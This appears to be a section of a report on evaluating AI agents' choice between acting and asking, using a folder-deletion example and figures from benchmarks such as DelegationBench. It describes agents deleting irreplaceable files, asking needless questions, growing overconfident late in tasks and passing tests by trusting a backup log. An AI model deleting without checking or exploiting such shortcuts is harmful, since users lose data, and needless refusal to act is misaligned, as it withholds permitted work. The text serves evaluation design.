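A developer should first put a value on each outcome, because agents with the same paired score can differ greatly in usefulness. In the folder example, deleting spare copies is worth 10, deleting sole copies is worth −200 and a question subtracts 1. Suppose the agent asks a needless question in a fraction n of the folders that are safe to delete, and deletes a fraction m of the folders it should have asked about. If 10% of folders hold sole copies and the user always answers correctly, the average value per folder is

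0.9 × (10 − n) + 0.1 × (−1 − 199m)

The table applies this to the two leading models in *AgentAbstain*, treating every failure to act as a needless question and every failure to abstain as a deletion. It also shows the results if only 0.1% of folders hold sole copies.

| Agent | Value if 10% hold sole copies | Value if 0.1% hold sole copies |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates of Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.9 | 9.83 |
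| Error rates of Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.5 | 9.71 |
| Always asks | 8.0 | 8.99 |
| Never asks | −11.0 | 9.79 |

The models' real error rates on folders would differ, but the comparison shows why the consequences of each kind of error matter. When sole copies are common, the more cautious model is worth over twice as much as the other, and always asking beats both. When sole copies are rare, the less cautious model does better than the more cautious one, and always asking is the worst choice.

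The next step is to build pairs of test cases from the tasks the agent will actually do. The two cases in each pair should differ in one detail that ought to change the agent's decision, such as whether a backup is complete. Several people should label the cases independently, ideally including some who will use the agent. If they disagree about whether the agent should ask, the developer should either record the disagreement or settle it with an explicit rule.

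The number of test cases needed depends on how serious a mistake would be. An agent that makes a given mistake 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests without making it, so thirty successful tests are weak evidence that an agent is safe with irreplaceable files. Rerunning the same few cases would reveal random variation but not new kinds of mistake.

The developer should run the cases in an isolated copy of the system and score both the commands and the final message. A command can be right without exactly matching the reference answer. In *DelegationBench*, a strict check accepted 600 of 1,011 calls (59%) to the proposed tools, but two people reviewing a sample estimated that about 95% of calls carried out the intended action. People should therefore check at least a sample of the results.

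The test should also continue after the agent asks. In *DelegationBench*, the agent acted after a plain "yes" to 97.5% of its simple permission questions, but to only a third of its questions about timing, which "yes" does not answer. The simulated user should give realistic replies, including some refusals, and the developer should check that the agent follows them. The developer should also record how often the agent names exactly what is missing when it stops, as *Designing for Doubt* recommends.

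The results should include both error rates, the number of questions asked and the outcomes that followed. Combining the error rates into one score hides the difference between an agent that interrupts too much and one that deletes too much. Reporting separate figures for each kind of action also helps, and separate figures for early and late stages of a task would reveal the late overconfidence that Lin and colleagues found.

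Finally, the developer should repeat the test under conditions that the agent did not meet in training or earlier tests. Even a change of wording can change the results. When *DelegationBench* presented the same decisions in five equivalent ways, the share in which a model chose to act varied by 4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. A new type of task can have a larger effect. Grok 4.1 Fast scored nearly 0.6 on the general questions that Ta and colleagues used, but slightly below zero when it had to help users choose products.

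The most useful test changes vary something that has always stayed the same, as the coin's position did in CoinRun. If every test folder comes with an accurate backup log, an agent can score perfectly by trusting the log. The developer should add folders whose log is missing, out of date or wrong, and check whether the agent looks for the backup copies before it deletes the originals.
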